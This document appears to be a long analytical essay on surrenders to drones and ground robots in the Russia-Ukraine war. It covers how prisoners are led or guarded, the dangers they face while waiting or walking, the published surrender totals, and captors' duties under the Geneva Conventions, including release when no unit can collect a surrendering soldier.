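An instruction from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence includes the same rule about a replacement drone. The rule matters on longer walks, which can outlast a drone's battery. If a small quadcopter has 30 minutes of useful flight, escorting someone on a four-kilometre walk takes at least two, and more if each has to keep enough power to fly home.

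A designer could copy most of these signals for an autonomous weapon. But the munition at the tree line would have trouble with the sixth step, because an aircraft that cruises at 100 kilometres an hour cannot lead a man at walking pace. It could circle over one point after another, which he might not understand, or it could include a request for a quadcopter in its alert.

The advance arrangement is harder to replace. Before the drone arrives, the coordinators know that the soldier wants to surrender, someone has chosen the route, and troops at the other end are expecting him. The man at the tree line has contacted nobody. For soldiers like him, I Want to Live's *About the project* advises going to the nearest Ukrainian position, discarding the weapon, raising the hands, if possible with a white cloth, shouting that they surrender, and approaching when told to. This works if Ukrainian soldiers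 are within earshot, but the page gives no signals to use with a drone.

In December 2022, Yatsenko said that more than a handful of Russians had surrendered to drones, but he would not give a number. He said there had been over 4,300 direct requests for information on how to surrender. Some of those callers were only asking, so the two figures don't give a success rate.

Leading the prisoner moves most of the danger from the soldiers to him, since he crosses the ground between the lines while they stay in cover. It also lets them watch how he behaves throughout the walk, before he is close enough to hurt them. The dangers of surrender at close range were in the news when Ukraine published its video. Meduza reports that footage had circulated on 18 November 2022 of the killing of at least ten Russian captives near Makiivka. An adviser in Ukraine's presidential office said that some of the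 Russians had opened fire while others were trying to surrender.

Several later cases follow the same pattern without a published appointment:

- Near Pokrovsk in July 2026, the 425th assault regiment shelled a Russian position with mortars and then sent a large quadcopter with a loudspeaker to tell the men to lay down their weapons. According to 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026), three Russians followed it to Ukrainian positions, where soldiers bandaged them and gave them water. The operation lasted two days.
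- In a forest in the Kharkiv region, drones of the 127th Mechanized Brigade watched and pursued a group of Russians for several hours before they dropped their weapons and signalled to the camera. A drone then guided them with a flashlight, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-run outlet.
- On the Russian side, a platoon commander told RIA Novosti's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) that a Ukrainian soldier had raised his hands and that a drone had escorted him to Russian positions. RIA is a state news agency, and the commander was its only source.

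The men near Pokrovsk said they had sometimes gone five days without water. Someone in that condition may be unable to walk four kilometres, and the pilot may not realise this until the person sits down.

### The Kharkiv region capture of July 2025

Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced on 9 July 2025 that it had taken a position and captured Russians in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. The brigade called this the first such operation in history. The Kyiv Independent (2025) noted that the brigade gave no exact date for the operation, but the video file is timestamped 8 July.

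The fullest account is Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, which draws on the operators' description. A first-person-view drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up the entrance to a dugout. As another explosive robot approached, two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign that read "We want to surrender". An operator flew down a Mavic, a small commercial quadcopter, and the Russians followed it to a spot where they lay face down. Humans operated all of these machines remotely.

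The brigade's phrase "without infantry", quoted in Hubina (2025), *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, is true only of the fighting. The drones escorted the Russians to Ukrainian positions, where people took them prisoner. Infantry had been standing by to clear the dugout after the strike and moved in once the Russians had surrendered. The operators therefore had a receiving unit nearby before they knew anyone would surrender.

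Accounts differ on the number of prisoners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that seventeen Russians came out with their hands up after a robot fired a rocket and broadcast a demand to surrender, and that a drone guided them to waiting soldiers. This differs so much from the operators' account that the newspaper may have been describing a different operation, although it also called the capture the first of its kind. For the July announcement, the figure of two prisoners is better supported because it comes from the crew and matches the published footage.

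This capture returned to the news in April 2026, when President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a position using only unmanned systems. Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* reported the operation as a first and did not mention the previous summer. Defense One identified it as the July 2025 operation, and the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, also dated it to the previous summer when he spoke to CNN. CNN said the claim to be first was hard to corroborate. Counting the April 2026 announcement as another robot capture would count the same prisoners twice.

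### A ground robot guards or carries the person

In January 2026, three Russians near Lyman surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot armed with a machine gun. Its manufacturer, DevDroid, published a video in which the men approach the robot one at a time, take off their gear and lie down beside it. The Droid could stay and cover the prisoners, unlike the robot in the July case, which carried explosives and would have destroyed itself by detonating them.

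Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* misleadingly called the Droid an autonomous combat machine. The same article says that the robot operates under remote supervision, with autonomous software that detects, locks onto and tracks targets. A supervised weapon can still count as autonomous, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the robot as remotely piloted and DevDroid's software as an aid that helps operators find people at longer range. Nothing published suggests that software recognised this surrender or decided to hold fire.

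The Lowy Institute also says the Lyman surrender was likely the first to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, which conflicts with the 3rd Assault Brigade's claim that the first was in July 2025. The disagreement is partly about whether a person counts as surrendering to a robot that is about to blow him up.

DevDroid said the mission did not expose Ukrainian soldiers to direct fire, according to UNITED24 Media. The published accounts cover only the middle of the handoff, when a robot held the three men. Someone still had to search them and take them away, but the accounts omit which unit did this and when.

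On this route, an operator might drive the robot to within speaking distance and have the person leave his weapon and equipment well away from the robot. The person would then lie down or sit where the camera can see his hands. The robot would stay until soldiers arrive, or lead him back at walking pace. If he cannot walk, he could climb or roll onto a cargo robot and ride.

The main advantage of a ground robot is endurance. The Lowy Institute reports that one armed with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days, presumably with maintenance, whereas small aircraft can fly for only minutes at a time. A robot could also bring water, a blanket and a wound dressing. If the prisoner has hidden a grenade, it would endanger the robot rather than a patrol.

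However, guarding is slow to set up and needs several people. Defense One reports that the operators of ground robots must stay in frequent contact with the pilots of the drones overhead. An analyst it quoted in 2026 did not think autonomous navigation on the ground was reliable yet. An autonomous munition that detects a surrender could reasonably request a remotely operated robot, but the munition's battery would usually run out before the robot arrived.

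No published account appears to describe a robot carrying a prisoner, though the machines could do it. Heavy ones carry up to 500 kilograms, according to Euromaidan Press, and Hubina notes that Ukrainian forces already use ground robots to evacuate their own wounded. Medics or comrades can load a wounded Ukrainian, but a wounded Russian lying alone in front of the trenches would have to climb onto the robot without help. If he has a broken leg or a chest wound, soldiers may still have to come and get him.

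### What the totals count

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that more than 100 Russian soldiers laid down their arms during the winter of 2025–26 thanks to unmanned systems. This is the best-known total. The Lowy Institute repeats it in an article about ground robots, so readers could easily mistake it for a count of surrenders to ground robots.

The figure of 100 surrenders is much broader, because it could include surrenders with infantry close by if a drone helped to bring them about. UNITED24 Media credits the surrenders to drone units and says that in several documented cases the operators kept the men in view and directed them towards Ukrainian lines until ground forces took them into custody. The figure does not show how many of the 100 surrendered to a machine with nobody nearby, how many reached custody by following a drone, or how many others tried to surrender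 and died.

Zelensky cited 22,000 ground-robot missions in three months, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August 2026 alone. These totals include supply runs and evacuations, so they do not measure how often soldiers surrender to robots. But they suggest that robots are now common enough near the front that a surrendering soldier has one within reach more often than in 2025.

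In September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps took more than 250 prisoners during an offensive called Operation Vivaldi, the largest recent capture and the hardest to attribute. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes robots dropped behind Russian lines and armoured carriers packed with explosives. The German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung reports in *„Trojanische“ Panzer und Kampfroboter zwingen russische Soldaten zur Kapitulation* (2026) that the robots were remotely controlled, and that nobody could independently check the corps' footage of prisoners walking through a forest.

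The corps' chief of staff explained the surrenders differently in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026). He said that the Russians were completely surrounded with nothing to eat or drink, and that whole units came out in an organised way with their officers. The robots may have helped to cut them off. But unlike the man at the tree line, a unit that walks out with its officer has someone to keep the group together and pass on instructions, which is most of the handoff.

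One side or the other released almost all of these accounts because the surrender had worked. The 3rd Assault Brigade uses its reputation for new technology to recruit, DevDroid sells robots, and RIA is unlikely to publish a story about a Ukrainian whom a Russian drone led into a minefield. Brigades have little reason to release video of a man who followed a drone and was killed, or who gave up waiting and went back to his trench. The cases therefore show that each route except carrying can work, but not how often it does.

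Ukrainian units also have a strong reason to take prisoners, because Ukraine can trade them for its own captured soldiers. Officers in these accounts repeatedly mention this pool of Russian prisoners, which they call the "exchange fund". A force that has no use for prisoners, or that launches autonomous weapons without assigning a unit to collect the people who surrender, would probably bring fewer of them into custody with the same machines.

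### How long custody takes

The Ukrainian accounts give some durations, but none gives the time from a person's first sign of surrender to when soldiers took hold of them.

| Case | Published time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| U-570, 1941 | About 11 hours | From the white sheet to the first ship; boarding came the next day |
| Faylaka Island, 1991 | Four days at most, if they were the same men | From the signals to the drone to the helicopter round-up |
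| Kharkiv region, July 2025 | 15 minutes | Taking the tree line around the dugout |
| Near Lyman, January 2026 | None | |
| 131st battalion, winter 2026 | Almost a day | The whole search, from the first information about the Russians |
| Near Pokrovsk, July 2026 | Two days | The whole operation, including mortar fire |

The 15 minutes an operator cited describe how quickly his side took over the Russian position, so it would be wrong to quote the figure as the time needed to collect a prisoner.

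Supply runs give a rough idea of how long a robot would take to reach someone who is surrendering, because it would cross much the same kind of ground. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute said that his unit's Termit robot made 18 sorties in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. That averages 4.9 hours per sortie, so if the outward journey took half that time, the robot needed nearly two and a half hours to arrive.

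The robot might not arrive at all. A Ukrainian officer told the institute that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough terrain. At that rate, a unit that sent three robots at once would have about a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and a lower chance if one Russian drone crew was watching the whole road.

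This proxy could be wrong in either direction, and for infantry on foot it is at best a guess. A supply run may start many kilometres behind the front, which makes it longer than a trip from the nearest trench. But it normally ends at a friendly position, and its crew can wait for fog or darkness, whereas a surrendering man is often beyond the last friendly position and has surrendered at a time not chosen for safe travel.

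Even so, two and a half hours is 15 times as long as the munition over the tree line can keep watching. If he can walk and someone can get a quadcopter to him in time, leading him out with it is probably the quickest route, and it puts the least burden on the receiving unit. But it leaves him alone in the open for an hour, in his own army's uniform and in view of both sides.

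## Dangers while waiting or walking to custody

A soldier who follows a drone for an hour, or waits half a day for a patrol, is unarmed on ground where two armies are still fighting. Even if the drone doesn't attack him, other weapons there could kill him. Nearly all the documented surrenders to drones involve remotely operated machines, and for many of them the only source is one of the armies.

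### Fire from his own army

Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of killing its own soldiers to stop them from surrendering. In February 2026, a drone was escorting two Russians, who were walking with raised hands towards Ukraine's 24th Mechanized Brigade near Chasiv Yar, when a first-person-view drone attacked them. One died and the other reached the Ukrainian positions unharmed. UNITED24 Media's *A Real Hero Is a Dead Hero* took the account from the I Want to Live project, which blamed a Russian crew for the attack.

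Other accounts from the Ukrainian side are similar:

- In May 2023, a Russian alone in a trench in Bakhmut begged a drone crew not to bomb him. They dropped him a letter explaining how to surrender, and he followed the drone to a Ukrainian position while his own side reportedly fired at his back, according to McShane (2023), in *Russian soldier ‘follows drone’ as he surrenders*.
- In October 2025, a Russian drone killed a Russian who was surrendering on the Orikhiv front, Ukraine's Southern Defence Forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025).
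- In January 2026, four Russians left a dugout on orders from a drone's loudspeaker. A Russian drone hit them on the way and two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026). ArmyInform is the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency.
- The same month, a captured Russian said that his own side had hunted him with mortars and drones as he followed a Ukrainian quadcopter. His captors published his testimony, and ArmyInform's *Russians attempted to kill their own soldiers who decided to surrender* (2026) repeated it.

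Russian media have carried similar accounts. A Russian soldier told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone had watched his unit take three prisoners near Rovnoe, in the Zaporizhzhia region, and that an attack drone then flew into the prisoners and killed them. A captured Ukrainian told RIA Novosti in September that Ukrainian drones had attacked his group as it came out to surrender. In June, the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) published a weaker, secondhand account from another prisoner. He said a Russian soldier had told him that a drone killed a surrendered Ukrainian whom the soldier had stayed behind with.

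Statements from captivity deserve little weight on their own. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Treatment of prisoners of war and persons hors de combat* (2023) found videos in which Russian forces had compelled captured Ukrainians to disparage their commanders. The Ukrainian accounts often come with footage, but footage of a drone hitting a man with his hands up doesn't show who was flying it. A Ukrainian crew that had not heard about the surrender could have killed some of these men, and Ukrainian forces would then have a strong motive to blame the Russians.

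Even so, Ukrainian reports from several units between 2023 and 2026 describe similar incidents. Fire from his own army is probably a recurring danger for a surrendering Russian. It is plausible for a surrendering Ukrainian too, though the evidence is thinner. Nobody can calculate a rate from these reports. Three of the six men in the Chasiv Yar and loudspeaker cases died, but the units published those cases because somebody had attacked the prisoners.

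Nothing that the capturing side does with its alert can prevent this. It can warn its own crews, but not the enemy's.

### Fire from the capturing side

A mortar crew or drone team that never received the alert may kill the surrendering soldier by mistake. There appears to be no confirmed public case from Ukraine, which is unsurprising, because his captors would have to admit the mistake. The clearest example is from 1941, when an aircrew bombed U-570 without knowing that the submarine had surrendered.

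UN investigators have documented deliberate killings much better than other dangers at this stage. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) examined 32 incidents in which Russian soldiers killed or wounded 101 Ukrainians who were surrendering or already captured. In one account, the surrender signal was seen and reported, but the commander ordered an attack anyway. A Russian deserter said he heard a radio report that an unarmed Ukrainian was waving a white cloth, and the commander replied with an order to drop a grenade on the man.

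By mid-2026, the UN Human Rights Office had verified that Russian forces had executed 129 Ukrainian prisoners and others hors de combat since February 2022. Several soldiers of Ukraine's 110th Brigade were killed while waiting for pickup, and the brigade accuses Russian forces of breaking an agreement to evacuate them. Euronews (2026) reports that Moscow rejects accusations of such killings.

Ukrainian soldiers have killed prisoners too. In the first year of the full-scale war, OHCHR documented the killing of at least 25 Russians who were prisoners or were wounded and hors de combat. The Commission wrote in March 2025 that it knew of no allegations since those from 2022 of Ukrainian troops shooting surrendering or captured Russians.

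### Crossfire and mines

Hardly anyone separately records the deaths of surrendering soldiers caught in crossfire, because they look like any other casualties. The closest UN evidence concerns prisoners already in custody. OHCHR received reports that Russian forces had put artillery beside at least two places where they held Ukrainians, which exposed the prisoners to return fire.

Crossfire can also make a surrendering soldier run for the nearest hole, possibly back towards his own trench. An autonomous weapon should not classify this as an escape attempt while shells are landing nearby.

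Mines endanger a surrendering soldier more when he walks than when he waits, since the drone he follows can fly straight over a minefield that he has to cross. In UN Geneva's *HRC 62 Human rights in Ukraine* (2026), the UN human rights chief said in July 2026 that drones and landmines had trapped thousands of civilians along the front in the Kherson region. If civilians who know the area can't leave, prisoners may not have a safe route either. Euromaidan Press' *Russian soldiers shelled by own forces while surrendering in Donetsk* describes Russian troops who had taken heavy losses from drones and minefields before some of them tried to surrender. Their own artillery then killed several, according to the Ukrainian brigade facing them.

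No published account seems to describe a drone leading a prisoner onto a mine, although both sides would have reason not to publish one. A human pilot can ask the local infantry which path they use, but an autonomous weapon would need to carry a current minefield map, which the enemy could recover if the weapon crashed.

### Wounds, cold and thirst

Many people surrender after an attack, so some are bleeding when they do. A tourniquet can keep a man alive, but he may lose the limb if the tourniquet stays on for many hours.

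Wounded soldiers have also been easy targets. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that both sides had committed war crimes by killing or wounding injured soldiers, mainly with drones. In November 2023, Russian drones dropped explosives on six badly wounded Ukrainians, two of whom seemed to be wearing tourniquets. In December 2024, a Ukrainian unit released a video in which its drone operators let a severely wounded Russian finish a cigarette before killing him.

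A wounded soldier may be unable to signal. In March 2022, Ukrainian troops in the Luhansk region surrounded fighters lying on the ground after an artillery attack and told them to say they were surrendering. Only a few did. Survivors told OHCHR that they then heard shots, and a Ukrainian soldier saying the others would have suffered more otherwise. Article 41 protects people whose wounds have left them defenceless even if they say nothing, so a weapon that recognises only raised hands would fail to identify them as protected.

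Drones also threaten rescuers. ZMINA's *In the Kharkiv region Russians shot four Ukrainian prisoners of war* cites analysts who say Russian drones killed wounded Ukrainians and members of the team evacuating them near Huliaipilske during the Easter ceasefire of April 2026. The analysts are Ukrainian, but OHCHR also reports that short-range drones have prevented evacuations from communities near the front.

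Prisoners can also die of their wounds after capture. OHCHR received credible allegations that two wounded Ukrainian prisoners died in April 2022 while Russian forces were moving them to a hospital in a civilian truck without proper care. In another case, Russian soldiers made two prisoners with broken legs crawl 500 to 700 metres to the nearest Russian position, and filmed them.

Captors on both sides have taken prisoners' jackets and boots, and some prisoners suffered from the cold as a result. A remote surrender could cause the same harm by accident. An operator may tell a man to take off his coat so that the camera can check for explosives. Someone then needs to tell him to put it back on, because the patrol may take six hours to reach him.

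Soldiers are often already thirsty when they surrender. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, repeating a report by the state broadcaster RT, described a Ukrainian captured near Kupiansk who said his group had been so short of water that they sometimes drank urine. If the alert gives only the time he raised his hands, nobody will know he has already gone days without enough to drink.

### What the captor owes

Three articles of the Third Geneva Convention apply to this period. Article 19 requires captors to evacuate prisoners as soon as possible to camps far enough away to be out of danger. Captors may temporarily keep back only prisoners whose wounds or sickness would make the journey riskier than staying, and they must not expose prisoners to unnecessary danger while they await evacuation. Article 20 requires captors to evacuate prisoners humanely, in conditions similar to those in which they move their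 own troops. Article 23 forbids sending prisoners to, or holding them in, places where fire from the combat zone may reach them. It also forbids using prisoners to shield a place from attack.

Article 23 is better read as a ban on leaving prisoners in the combat zone unnecessarily or bringing them back into it, with Article 19 governing the way out. A literal reading would make most captures at the front unlawful, because the prisoner is already under fire and any way out crosses the combat zone.

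The ICRC's commentary, which Jasutis and colleagues quote, allows a short delay because fighting units rarely have the means to take prisoners to the rear. Under the commentary, prisoners are "unnecessarily exposed" if they come under enemy fire "when it was possible to provide them with shelter". A commander therefore doesn't breach Article 19 simply because a shell hits a waiting prisoner, but probably does if nobody directed the prisoner to an empty cellar 50 metres away.

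Brian Jones, an American major who teaches national security law, reads the article similarly in *Surrender as a Weapon* (Articles of War, 2026). Danger on the evacuation route can justify a brief delay, but the longer prisoners stay near the front, the harder it becomes to feed and protect them, and a delay that was necessary at first can become neglect.

Ukraine's 24th Mechanized Brigade said that during the Easter ceasefire in April 2026, Russian drones killed three wounded Russian soldiers, captured a day earlier, as they moved to the rear on crutches. The brigade said it had dressed the prisoners in neutral uniforms and evacuated them first to find out whether Russia would respect the truce before the brigade moved its own wounded. The Kyiv Independent could not verify this account (Fenbert, 2026, *Russia accidentally kills its own soldiers while violating Easter truce*). The brigade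 told the story to accuse Russia, which makes its admission about the test more believable.

Article 19 required the brigade to evacuate the men, and a ceasefire was a sensible time to do it. But using them to test whether a route was safe for others is very hard to reconcile with the ban on unnecessary danger, or with Article 20's comparison with the captor's own troops. The same objection would apply to a drone that led a prisoner down an unproven path to check the path for mines.

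The duty to collect the wounded applies even before capture. Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention requires each side to take all possible measures, without delay, to search for the wounded and sick, collect them and see that they receive care. This includes the enemy's wounded, so each side must search for a wounded soldier under a circling munition even if nobody can surrender to an aircraft. Medics need not cross ground where drones are killing stretcher parties, but their commander must then look for another way, such as a robot, a local truce or a wait until dark.

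### A drone with nobody near it

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte's questions about airdropped supplies and forward medics concerned remotely operated drones. They also asked whether prisoners would receive protection in a chemical or radiological attack. At the time, none of this seemed to have happened in Ukraine's surrender programme.

The duties owed to a prisoner are harder to determine when a munition has detected the surrender by itself. The munition carries no water and will be gone in ten minutes. Any help must come from people who have read its alert, so their duties depend on what they can send. A unit with a spare cargo drone overhead would struggle to justify leaving the prisoner without water overnight, but a unit that is under assault and has lost all its drones could easily justify it.

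Medical help is the most difficult case. A drone can drop a dressing, and an operator can explain through a loudspeaker how to use it, but a man with a chest wound needs someone to treat him in person. If the force can't send anyone, it should at least keep updating the alert so that the next patrol or robot in the area can look for him. Surrendering soldiers may also need protection from gas or radiation. Eight of the Ukrainian guards captured at the Chornobyl nuclear plant complained to OHCHR that their captors had held them in the plant's more contaminated zone. For a man in the open, the practical response would be to move him upwind before settling his status.

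### Whether attackers must count him

Suppose a mortar crew wants to destroy a machine gun 60 metres from the man at the tree line. The law forbids them to aim at him. Their commander must also judge whether the attack is proportionate, meaning that the expected incidental harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether the man's likely death counts as part of that harm.

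Jasutis and colleagues write that an attack on a lawful target may incidentally injure people who have surrendered, provided the harm isn't excessive. They rely on Additional Protocol I, but Article 51 of the protocol defines the harm as "incidental loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects", and a surrendering soldier is not a civilian. The American Law of War Manual has taken the narrower view that harm to wounded soldiers doesn't count in the proportionality assessment, on the grounds that they accepted the risk of being near military operations, though it still calls for feasible precautions to spare them.

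The narrow view fits the wording better, but it has an ugly result. A commander could bomb a truck beside sixty disarmed prisoners and give their deaths no weight, while the presence of two farmers in the same field might make the attack unlawful. It is also odd to say that a man who has just tried to leave the battle accepts its risks. Jasutis and colleagues' position is more convincing in principle, even if it goes slightly beyond the text of the article they rely on.

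If prisoners count in the proportionality assessment, the risk to one man would seldom rule out an attack on a machine gun that is killing people, but the risk to twenty could easily rule out an attack on an empty truck beside them. Precautions are more useful than proportionality for protecting a lone prisoner. Whether or not prisoners count in that assessment, the crew may have to wait ten minutes or choose a smaller shell if doing so would hinder them little. For autonomous weapons, the decision whether to count prisoners needs to be explicit, because software that estimates only civilian casualties will give them no weight even if nobody decided that it should.

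### Comparing a wait with a walk

Nobody has published the hourly risk to a surrendering soldier, so the figures here are invented. If he faces a constant death rate of *r* per hour, his chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−*rt*).

| What he does | Death rate per hour | Time | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits in the open | 5% | 1 hour | 95% |
| Waits in the open | 5% | 12 hours | 55% |
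| Waits in the open | 5% | 24 hours | 30% |
| Walks out at once | 20% | 1 hour | 82% |
| Waits in the open, then walks out | 5%, then 20% | 13 hours | 45% |
| Waits in good shelter | 1% | 12 hours | 89% |

Walking is four times as dangerous per hour as waiting in the open, but the walk is still safer than a wait of more than four hours. Planners are likely to forget the fifth row. If troops come on foot to fetch the surrendering soldier, he still has to walk back with them over the same ground, so he faces the danger of the wait as well as that of the walk.

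A constant rate is a simplification, because most of the men in the accounts from both armies came under attack as they left cover or walked, and a bleeding man's risk rises with each hour. A lower rate would also favour waiting if the later journey were much safer.

### The whole chain

Survival is only one step. Suppose the weapon detects 90 per cent of surrenders, 70 per cent of the alerts for those get through, a unit sets out in 80 per cent of the cases it hears about, and 55 per cent of the people it sets out for survive a 12-hour wait. The share who reach custody is then

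0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.55 ≈ 0.28.

In this calculation, nearly three-quarters of the people who surrender never reach custody, even though each step looks tolerable on its own. The calculation counts everyone the weapon misses as lost, although some would find their own way to the enemy's lines. It also assumes that a unit that sets out always arrives and that the journey back is safe.

| Change | Share reaching custody |
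|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| The weapon detects every surrender | 31% |
| A second kind of radio link raises delivery to 88% | 35% |
| A unit always sets out | 35% |
| The wait falls from 12 hours to 6 | 37% |
| Shelter cuts the death rate to 1% an hour | 45% |

On these figures, survival is the step most worth improving, and shelter would improve it more than halving the wait would. Perfect detection would add three percentage points, although detection gets most of the scholarly attention. This ranking would change for a weapon that missed half of all surrenders. The 80 per cent could also fall sharply if many people surrendered at once, and according to US Army doctrine quoted by Jones, American forces have consistently underestimated how many prisoners they would take.

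Averages can hide large differences between sectors, because the drones that kill waiting prisoners also deter patrols from setting out to collect them. Suppose half of all surrenders happen in quiet sectors, where a unit always sets out and 90 per cent of prisoners survive, and half in violent ones, where a unit sets out 60 per cent of the time and 20 per cent survive. The averages for those two steps are still 80 and 55 per cent, but 57 per cent of those who surrender in the quiet sectors reach custody, compared with 8 per cent in the violent ones. Armies are more likely to send autonomous weapons instead of infantry to the violent sectors.

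### Reducing the danger

*Guiding a prisoner to cover* is the simplest measure, needing little more than a loudspeaker and a view of the ground. Near Kupiansk, according to the RT account in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Ukrainians in a dugout had just told Russian troops that they would surrender when a heavy Ukrainian drone bombed it, and only one of them survived. If the story is true, the Ukrainian army knew exactly where the dugout was, so a prisoner may be safer in a ditch or cellar some distance from his old position. A roof will also hide him from the weapon monitoring him, and an unfamiliar cellar may contain a rifle, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for a wait of several hours.

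*Dropping supplies* takes a second aircraft. OHCHR puts a prisoner's daily need for drinking water at 2.5 to 3 litres, or about three kilograms, which requires a heavy drone. A smaller drone could bring half a litre and a dressing. The crew in Bakhmut who dropped a letter to the Russian in the trench had already solved most of the problem of getting items to a surrendering soldier. A drop can reveal the soldier's position, so there should be only one, early on, before he moves to cover.

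*Keeping a weapon overhead* keeps the no-fire area up to date and alerts the receiving unit if the surrendering soldier moves. It does little to stop an attack by his own side, because a munition built to hit ground targets can't normally intercept another drone. The Russians near Kupiansk said they launched first-person-view drones against the bomber to protect the men about to become their prisoners. This was the most active protection in any of these accounts, but it came too late for most of the group. A circling aircraft also gives away the soldier's position, so once he is in cover, an unarmed drone watching from farther off may be safer for him.

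*Choosing when to move* depends on the risks of both waiting and walking. If darkness cut the death rate on the walk from 20 to 5 per cent an hour, a soldier in the open should wait for it only if night were less than three hours away. In shelter, with a death rate of 1 per cent an hour, he could wait up to 15 hours and still lower his overall risk. Darkness may help less than that, since the published image of the Chasiv Yar attack is thermal, and thermal cameras work in the dark. Fog or heavy rain could be better cover because they ground many small drones. A bleeding man who can walk should usually go at once, even in daylight, because shelter won't stop the bleeding.

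## When no unit can come, and whether quarter has been given

Suppose the alert from the munition over the tree line gets through at 14:21, and headquarters replies that it can't send anyone. The only platoon within reach is under attack, and enemy drones are watching the road. The munition has nine minutes of battery left. The man below still has his hands up and doesn't know that nobody is coming.

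Article 41(3) of Additional Protocol I covers a closely related case, in which people entitled to prisoner-of-war protection have fallen into an enemy's power "under unusual conditions of combat which prevent their evacuation". Their captors must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety.

The Air and Missile Warfare Manual, a 2010 expert restatement of the law, reaches a similar conclusion. Jasutis and colleagues quote its statement that the duty is "not necessarily to detain surrendering enemy personnel, but to desist from further attack". A unit that cannot escort its prisoners to a camp must let them go unharmed.

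Jasutis and colleagues apply this to a platoon that has put 60 prisoners in a building 500 metres away, with four guards. A battle starts and the commander orders the guards back to their positions. The guards must obey, and they may not harm the prisoners first, even if the prisoners are likely to rejoin their own army. They also may not take the prisoners along, because the trenches are more dangerous than the building.

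Some lawyers would say that Article 41(3) doesn't apply to the man at the tree line because he is not yet in anyone's power. That makes little practical difference if the ban on attack still protects him, since his enemies can then only collect him or let him go.

### Releasing someone from the air

If a munition flies off in silence, the man has been abandoned rather than released, because he doesn't know whether he may leave or whether the next aircraft will attack him if he does. With a loudspeaker, the munition could broadcast that nobody can collect him, that he is free to go, and that there is a ditch 40 metres to his left. The message could also include directions for surrendering later, such as following the stream after dark and calling out at the bridge.

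The offer to walk in later matters because returning to his own lines may be the soldier's most dangerous choice. His own army may have seen him raise his hands, and both armies in Ukraine have been accused of killing their own men for trying to surrender. Feasible precautions for his safety could therefore include a route to the opposing lines as well as permission to go back.

The weapon should also tell friendly crews that it has released him. Otherwise, a crew that sees him walking towards his own lines may think he is escaping and has therefore lost his protection. Article 41(3) sets no time at which a released soldier becomes a lawful target again. The duty to take precautions would mean little if a mortar crew could lawfully kill him five minutes later, so it should at least cover an unarmed man on his way out. Once he is back with his unit and carrying a rifle, his enemy may attack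 him like anyone else there.

### Whether a planned shortage is unusual

An army that sends munitions without infantry knows in advance that nobody will be able to collect prisoners. One could argue that this shortage of personnel cannot be "unusual", because the army planned it.

But the standard example of Article 41(3) is a planned shortage too. The diplomats who negotiated the article had in mind long-distance patrols, which go far behind enemy lines without the means to hold or evacuate prisoners. Such a patrol deliberately goes without guards because it has to be small to do its job, and its commander knows before it leaves that any prisoners will be a problem. So conditions can still be unusual even when the shortage was foreseen.

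A better test is how the force normally fights. If an army has receiving units along most of its front and one munition detects a surrendering soldier across a flooded river, the conditions are unusual. They aren't unusual if the army launches 300 munitions a week into a sector for three months and never puts infantry within 20 kilometres of it. Release is then the normal way of dealing with prisoners there, although the article was meant for exceptions.

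If the shortage doesn't count as unusual, the planners may have breached the duty to evacuate prisoners, but nobody gains a right to attack the prisoners. The man at the tree line should still be released, with precautions taken for his safety. The blame falls on the planners, which seems right, since neither he nor the munition's crew could do anything about the shortage.

A force might try to avoid these duties by leaving its alerts unread. Courts could discourage that by treating deliberate ignorance harshly, as the Judge Advocate suggested in the von Ruchteschell case.

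### Surrendering to a machine and fighting again

Release creates a problem that Sparrow raises in a footnote and credits to Shane Dunn of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. It starts from the likelihood that autonomous weapons will be unable to take anyone into custody, and runs as follows:

1. Enemy soldiers know that the weapon cannot take them prisoner.
2. They can surrender to it to avoid an attack, without giving up their ability to fight later.
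3. If no crewed unit nearby can capture them, they are within their rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time.
4. Commanders who understand this may suspect that every surrender to a machine is false.

Sparrow calls that outcome disastrous, because soldiers who really wanted to surrender would also lose their protection. He writes about ethics, not law, but the third step is legally plausible too. If nobody has captured a soldier and the weapon has left him, he has no captor to escape from. He also hasn't deceived anyone if he meant to become a prisoner and gave up waiting after six hours.

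A soldier who planned from the start to wait until the battery ran out never intended to stop fighting and place himself under enemy control, which Sparrow includes in the definition of surrender. But he raises his hands, waits, and leaves, just as a sincere soldier does. This tactic costs less than buying a jammer, and a squad of eight could use up a munition by standing in a field for ten minutes.

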